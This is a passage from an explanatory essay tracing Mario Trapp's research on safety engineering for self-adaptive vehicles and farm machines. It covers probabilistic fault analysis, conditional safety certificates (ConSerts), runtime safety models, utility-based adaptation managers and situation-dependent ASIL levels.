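- off: 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

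Among a million cars, 990 would be using the substitute and 10 would have no yaw rate.

The assumption of independence strongly affects the result. If both methods also need the same power supply, which fails with a probability of 0.0001, the probability of "off" rises to about 0.00011. That is eleven times as high, even though the power supply is more reliable than either method. In a car, many calculations share the same few sensors, so multiplying probabilities by hand would often give a wrong answer. A BDD treats a shared failure as a single event wherever it appears in the tree.

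A plain fault tree does not represent time, so if the yaw rate depends on the acceleration and the acceleration on the yaw rate, tracing the causes back would never end. Adler, Förster and Trapp had left out timing. Adler, Domis and colleagues (2007) added it in *Probabilistic analysis of safety-critical adaptive systems with temporal dependences*. With a delay, a component's configuration depends on what the other component did earlier, so the circular dependence becomes a sequence of states. A Markov chain can describe this sequence by giving the probability of moving from each state to the next. Adler, Domis and colleagues (2008) presented this work to reliability engineers in Las Vegas as *Probabilistic assessment of safety-critical adaptive systems, considering signal delays and cycles*.

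They wanted the probabilities mainly to measure reliability and safety. For reliability, they combined the probability of violating each functional requirement with a factor for that requirement's importance. The results can also help a manufacturer decide which configurations need the most safety work, although a rare configuration may do more harm than a common one.

Driving conditions can also trigger adaptation, and component failure rates don't cover them. For example, the steering-based calculation becomes unusable when the wheels are likely to slip, as on an icy road. To include this case, engineers need an estimate of how often cars drive on ice, which varies far more between Norway and Sicily than a sensor's failure rate does.

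### What the proofs leave open

A proof about the model applies to the car only if the car behaves like the model. Adler, Schaefer and Schuele made a mismatch less likely with a framework in Simulink, a common tool for developing control software, from which they could generate code. But mistakes can be made before the code is generated, like the mislabelled motion detectors in the 2006 paper. Checking the generic properties would be unlikely to reveal such a mistake, because the occupancy component can still enter and leave all its configurations as intended.

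The models also measure time in cycles rather than milliseconds. If, for example, a chain of adaptations takes ten cycles of 10 milliseconds each, a car at 100 km/h travels almost 3 metres before the last component reacts. Schüle listed two related problems as future work: determining the longest time a program can take to run, and handling continuous quantities such as speed.

The checker covers all combinations of labels, including very unlikely ones, but like a guard, it can't detect a wrong label. In the yaw-rate example, if the car's diagnostics miss 1% of sensor failures, then 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 of all cars, or ten in a million, use a faulty reading labeled "measured". About as many have no yaw rate at all. The calculation above wrongly counts the components in these mislabeled cases as having switched to the substitute or to "off". Cars with a mislabeled reading may well be in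 more danger than those whose component has switched off, because nothing in them adapts to the fault.

Finally, the model contains no other traffic, so a car can satisfy every property above and still be in danger. For example, traction control may fall back to opening the throttle very cautiously. Pulling away slowly is fine in a car park but may be dangerous when turning onto a fast road in front of a lorry. Engineers who fix the rules in advance have to decide whether such a fallback is acceptable without knowing which situation the driver will be in. If they plan for the worst one, they may have to disable the function in many situations where it would have been harmless.

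## From design-time models to safety decisions in operation

Model checking needs a complete model of the system, and sometimes nobody has one. For example, a farmer may couple one manufacturer's baler to another's tractor. If both follow a common communication standard, the baler can control the tractor's speed and steering, so a fault in the baler could set the tractor moving. Each manufacturer has made its own machine safe, but no engineer has examined the two together.

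In his 2015 habilitation thesis, Trapp calls such machines open adaptive systems, which connect during operation to systems their designers did not know and adapt to them. Cars that negotiate the right of way at a crossroads would be another example. A carmaker normally integrates its suppliers' parts and is responsible for the result. At the crossroads, however, the cars meet "as equals", as Fraunhofer IESE's *ConSerts* puts it, and nobody has that role. Trapp concluded that the machines must complete part of the safety assessment themselves. The result should be at least as safe as if engineers had integrated the machines during development.

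### Certificates with conditions

Trapp worked out a way to do this with Daniel Schneider, a colleague at Fraunhofer IESE. Schneider and Trapp (2011) described conditional safety certificates (ConSerts) at a conference on self-adaptive systems. A journal article by the two followed in 2013, as did Schneider's doctoral thesis.

A ConSert lists several alternative guarantees and the conditions for each, whereas an ordinary certificate confirms that a fixed system meets a fixed set of safety requirements. Safety experts examine all the alternatives during development, and only the choice between them is left for operation. The machine carries the certificate in a form that its software can evaluate.

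A condition can be a demand or a piece of runtime evidence. A demand is a guarantee that the machine needs from another machine. Runtime evidence is a check that the machines carry out themselves, often of facts that no single manufacturer can know. Suppose a function uses two speed signals so that it still works if one fails. If both signals come from the same sensor in a third machine, the second is useless as a backup. Trapp describes a check for this case in which each machine reports which services its signals depend on, and the check fails if both signals depend on the same service.

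Software can compare guarantees with demands only if both use the same terms, so ConSerts use a shared classification of service failures. A service can provide a wrong value, provide it too early or too late, fail to provide one, or provide one when it should not. Engineers can add a numerical limit, for example that an acceleration command must lie within 0.5 m/s² of the intended value. They also attach an integrity level, which expresses how much confidence the guarantee deserves.

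The conditions for each guarantee form a logical formula, for example:

guarantee = (demand₁ ∧ demand₂ ∧ evidence₁) ∨ (demand₃ ∧ evidence₂)

The evaluation starts with the machines that do not depend on others and passes their guarantees on to the machines that depend on them. Each machine checks its guarantees from best to worst and offers the first one whose formula is true. If no formula is true, it offers a default guarantee, which may provide no assurance.

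MARS selects configurations in much the same way. The machine stores the formulas as BDDs, the diagrams that the model checker used during development. If a component has several configurations, each has its own ConSert, so the component's guarantees can change when it reconfigures.

### The baler and the tractor

Trapp's thesis includes part of a certificate for a round baler, which rolls cut hay or straw into bales. The certificate's best guarantee has level c on a scale for agricultural machinery that runs from a to e. One promise within that guarantee, that the baler will not make a stationary tractor accelerate by itself, has the stricter level d.

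Before evaluating this guarantee, the baler checks three general conditions. Both machines must comply with ISOBUS, the communication standard for tractors and the implements they pull. The baler must pass a self-test, and the two machines must be able to work together. The guarantee then depends on several demands concerning steering commands, speed commands and the power take-off, the shaft through which the tractor drives the baler. It also requires runtime evidence that the function preventing operation at standstill still works.

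As a constructed example, suppose the tractor accepts speed commands only from an implement that rules out self-acceleration at level d. If every check succeeds, the tractor lets the baler control its speed. If the standstill function later fails, the runtime evidence becomes false. Unless the certificate offers another way to reach the guarantee, the baler falls back to its default, which carries no safety guarantee. The two machines then degrade gracefully together, as the tractor stops accepting the baler's commands and the farmer has to control the speed by hand.

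ConSerts work only where an industry has agreed on common services and types of failure, as agriculture has with ISOBUS. Trapp states that ConSerts cannot safely integrate systems that follow different standards. They are also hard to write. In a later paper on vehicles that drive in close formation, Schneider and co-authors wrote that engineering ConSerts systematically is a complex task that research had not sufficiently addressed. Trapp reports successful projects with industry, so writing ConSerts seems to be laborious but feasible.

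### How much should the machine decide?

In *Safety Assurance of Open Adaptive Systems*, Trapp and Schneider (2014) compared ConSerts with other ways to make such systems safe. One was to check every possible adaptation beforehand, but engineers cannot know then which systems will connect. Another was to add a "safety bag", a monitor that detects dangerous behaviour and intervenes, so that nobody has to assess the adaptation itself. Trapp and Schneider thought this still had very limited effect in practice.

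They preferred safety models at runtime, meaning safety engineering models that the system itself evaluates while operating. A ConSert is the simplest kind. The survey describes four steps, each of which gives the machine more to decide:

| Model used in operation | What the machine can do |
|---|---|
| Safety certificate | Choose among guarantees that experts have approved |
| Safety case, the full argument for why a system is safe | Switch to another line of argument and repeat predefined tests |
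| Verification models | Change the tests themselves |
| Hazard analysis and risk assessment | Identify new hazards and change the safety goals |

Trapp and Schneider expected that the more a method left to the machine, the less willing authorities would be to accept it. They thought certificates were the most likely to be accepted and called acceptance of the last step "quite improbable". These were estimates, since nobody had practical experience with such approvals.

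Standards such as IEC 61508 prohibit dynamic reconfiguration, which remained the most direct objection to the approach, as Trapp and Schneider conceded. Trapp replied in the 2015 thesis that the standards rest on outdated methods, but he accepted their basic ideas. He argued that engineers should match each safety activity in operation with the corresponding activity during development and show that the operational activity is at least as safe.

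The survey's second objection is that runtime models add complexity, which can make a system harder to assure. Trapp and Schneider's answer was to keep the models simple and verify the evaluation software during development. This is convincing for ConSerts, which only require a machine to evaluate logical formulas and run predefined checks, but less so for machines that devise their own tests. Trapp writes that qualifying methods for doing this can be harder than proving the safety of the system itself.

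### From broken sensors to unpredictable surroundings

After Trapp moved to Munich, he applied safety models at runtime to autonomous vehicles. Trapp, Weiß and Schneider (2018), in *Towards safety-awareness and dynamic safety management*, proposed that a system should monitor itself, use safety models to assess how safe it is, and plan its adaptations accordingly. They illustrated this with a single car. Weiss and Trapp (2019), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, added that engineers who fix everything in advance have to make very strict worst-case assumptions, which would make it impossible to develop autonomous systems at reasonable cost.

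Trapp set out his wider position in four articles on resilience. In the first, Fraunhofer IKS's *Understanding resilience* (2022), he defines resilience as "optimizing utility whilst preserving safety in uncertain contexts". The computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie had defined it as the persistence of dependability in the face of change. Trapp included utility because customers buy a system for what it does, not because it is safe.

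Trapp also distinguishes reliability, which tends to concern faults inside a system, from resilience, which concerns changes in its surroundings, including unforeseen ones. The early work dealt largely with internal faults, although it also considered icy roads. Trapp compares a resilient system to an ant colony that survives in a new habitat by changing its behaviour.

In Fraunhofer IKS's *The Complexity Challenge* (2022), Trapp calls adaptation by predefined rules, as in MARS, "planned adaptation". He still sees a "huge advantage" in it, because engineers can verify every configuration during development, but he now argues that they cannot describe the surroundings of systems such as driverless cars in enough detail. A car that analyses its situation while driving has an easier task in some respects, because it deals with one situation at a time, needs only one solution, and can use measured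 values instead of worst-case assumptions.

Such a car can still use only the concepts that engineers have given it. In Trapp's example, a car that has no concept of a camel can still infer that it cannot drive through one on the road, because the camel is a solid body. When its concepts are insufficient, the car has to react safely, with an emergency stop if necessary, and engineers can extend its models later. This assumes that the car detects when its concepts are insufficient, much as MARS assumed that something would detect a failed sensor. An emergency stop on a motorway can itself be dangerous.

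### Three levels of awareness

In Fraunhofer IKS's *Adaptive Safety Control* (2023), Trapp classifies safety models at runtime by how much of the engineers' reasoning they include. He distinguishes between awareness of architecture, of requirements and of risk.

At the architecture level, the system has information on which configurations it may use under which conditions. Trapp again uses the yaw-rate sensor as an example. A car drives into a cold, foggy valley, and the drop in temperature disturbs the sensor's calibration. An estimate replaces the measured value, and the components that depend on it adapt in a chain reaction. In his newer example, a vision system based on machine learning reports high uncertainty, and the car may have to use other sensors, combine their data differently or change how it plans its route.

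In both cases, each configuration has a contract whose assumptions serve as a guard and whose guarantees serve as an influence rule. The assumptions can also concern the surroundings, for example that the road is dry. However, a vision system that reports a wrong result with high confidence triggers no adaptation, and neither does a wrongly labelled sensor signal.

At the requirements level, the system can change what it has to do to be safe. Trapp describes a small automated bus that stops when pedestrians come too close. In a crowd, this rule would keep it from ever starting again, so from a standstill it follows a different safety concept, moving slowly into gaps while checking that people notice it and make way.

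A simpler example is the distance a car keeps from the vehicle in front. Trapp criticizes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published set of rules for automated driving, as too inflexible because the right distance depends on the road. The basic physics shows how much:

braking distance = *v*² / (2*a*)

A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 12 metres to stop on a dry road, where it can brake at 8 m/s², and about 48 metres on snow, where it can brake at 2 m/s². A rule that always assumed snow would make the car allow four times the braking distance it needs on a dry road.

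At the risk level, the system itself would judge whether a risk is acceptable. Trapp wrote in 2023 that no existing approach did this, which he considered good.

### A manager instead of fixed priorities

Trapp kept two principles from his early work. In Fraunhofer IKS's *Understanding Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022), he still separates adaptation from the ordinary functions and still recommends predefined configurations for safety-relevant systems. But he no longer wants fixed rules to select among them. A central adaptation manager monitors the system and its surroundings. Where each MARS component follows its own priorities, the manager chooses for the whole system, with *U* for utility:

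overall configuration = the allowed *c* with the highest *U*(*c*, current situation)

As a constructed example, suppose a component has two allowed configurations, worth 9 and 8 points. The first uses so much computing power that another function drops from 9 points to 4. Fixed priorities would select the first, for a total of 13. A manager that compares totals for the whole system would select the second, for a total of 17.

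Guards therefore still limit what is allowed, but the manager has replaced the priorities. The change from the early method is smaller than Trapp's criticism of hard-coded rules might suggest. He mainly criticizes the scattered if-then-else statements he already wanted to replace in 2005, and the early method allowed some central influence through its "global segments".

Trapp's manager gets information about the effects of each configuration from models, so it partly avoids the frequent redesigns that Adler, Schaefer and Schuele had expected central controllers to need. But central optimisation makes an old problem, endless switching between configurations, harder to solve. Trapp argues that an explicit set of configurations allows engineers to rule out both inconsistent combinations and endless switching. This is plausible for inconsistent combinations, but to rule out endless switching,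 engineers also have to analyse how the manager chooses. If two configurations have almost the same utility, small changes in a sensor reading could make the manager alternate between them. Trapp also wants the manager to learn over time, and a proof about its original behaviour might then no longer apply.

In *Modeling Safe Adaptation Spaces for Self-Adaptive Systems Using Contextual Safety Concept Trees*, Kreutz, Weiss and Trapp (2025) offer a way to limit what the manager can do wrong. Engineers model the conditions under which configurations are safe and can assess this model during development. In operation, the system combines imprecise observations from several sources to determine which configurations are currently safe. It can then search these freely for the most useful one. Kreutz and colleagues tested the method in a case study with a mobile robot.

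This division of labour seems the most promising part of the later work, because a poor choice of utility function makes the robot less useful but not unsafe. However, it depends on correct observations and does not by itself show that switching between two safe configurations is safe. Kreutz and colleagues call the verification of safety in self-adaptive systems an "unresolved research challenge".

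### Who decides what risk is acceptable?

In 2023, Trapp insisted that this decision should stay with people: "we reason about risk and define rules that the system will follow". But *Resilience Revisited* (Trapp, 2025), a September 2025 talk, presents hazard analysis and risk assessment in operation, a step he and Schneider had said was unlikely to be accepted.

His example is an adaptive cruise control that accelerates without a command. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, rates such a hazard by how often the situation occurs (exposure, E), how hard it is for people to avoid harm (controllability, C) and how bad the injuries would be (severity, S). These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D is the strictest.

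| Situation | Exposure | Controllability | Severity | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, stopping at a pedestrian crossing | E4 | C3 | S2 | C |
| Highway | E4 | C1 | S3 | B |

The standard's table is equivalent to adding the three numbers, with a total of 7 giving A, 8 B, 9 C and 10 D. During development, engineers apply the strictest result to every situation. In this example, they assign ASIL C to the requirement that the car avoid unintended acceleration of more than 2 m/s² for more than one second. In operation, the car would estimate whether it is in a city or on a highway, whether it is raining and how fast it is going, and adjust the required level. The car cannot raise a component's ASIL while driving, because the ASIL prescribes how rigorously engineers develop the component. But it could, for example, use a component developed to level B on the highway and switch it off in the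 city.

The 2025 example is largely consistent with Trapp's position in 2023 because it relies on human-defined rules. In the 2014 survey, hazard analysis in operation meant that a system would identify new hazards by itself. In the 2025 example, engineers have already supplied the hazard, the situations and the rating scale, and the car only calculates the result. Trapp had discussed similar calculations in 2023 and classified them as adapting requirements, not as reasoning about risk, so by his own standard the new label overstates what the car does.

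The car also needs a rule for when it is unsure where it is. Suppose it estimates a 90% probability of being on a highway and a 10% probability of being in a city. Averaging the totals by probability gives 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 9 = 8.1, which is closest to level B. A more cautious rule would require level C as long as the city remains a realistic possibility. Choosing between these rules is a judgement about acceptable risk, so engineers have to make it in advance, and it has to hold for combinations of circumstances they have never examined individually. Trapp's slides also assign an ASIL to the position and map data, which makes sense because a wrong position could lower the level just as the car approaches a pedestrian crossing.

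The talk includes another way to keep complicated software away from safety decisions. A "safety player" serves only as the last line of defence, while a "counter-player" optimises the car's usefulness without triggering the safety player. The counter-player can use AI and cloud data because it is outside the safety-critical path. The safety player sends it a value from 0 to 1 that shows how close an intervention is, so that the counter-player can change its behaviour in time. This resembles the safety bag of 2014, but with an earlier warning.

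Trapp argues that conservative safety monitors mix comfort with safety by assuming gentle braking instead of the hardest braking physically possible. His slides show the braking distance shrinking from 24.1 to 9.6 metres, which matches a car braking from 50 km/h at 4 and 10 m/s² respectively. Braking at 10 m/s² requires good tyres on a dry road, so even a simple safety player would need reliable information about the road surface before allowing the shorter distance.

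Trapp still works on design-time analysis. TUM's 2026 publication list includes Shentu and Trapp's *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI*, which concerns the technique he used in 2007 to calculate how likely each configuration is.

Trapp doubts that any central unit could ensure safety in large groups of connected machines and people. In the 2025 talk, he proposes a "safety constitution" as a thought experiment. Operators and policymakers would make common rules, some parts of the network would enforce them, and a judicial body could ban systems or their manufacturers. The farmer's tractor and baler already depend on a modest version of such rules, since their certificates are useless unless both manufacturers follow ISOBUS.
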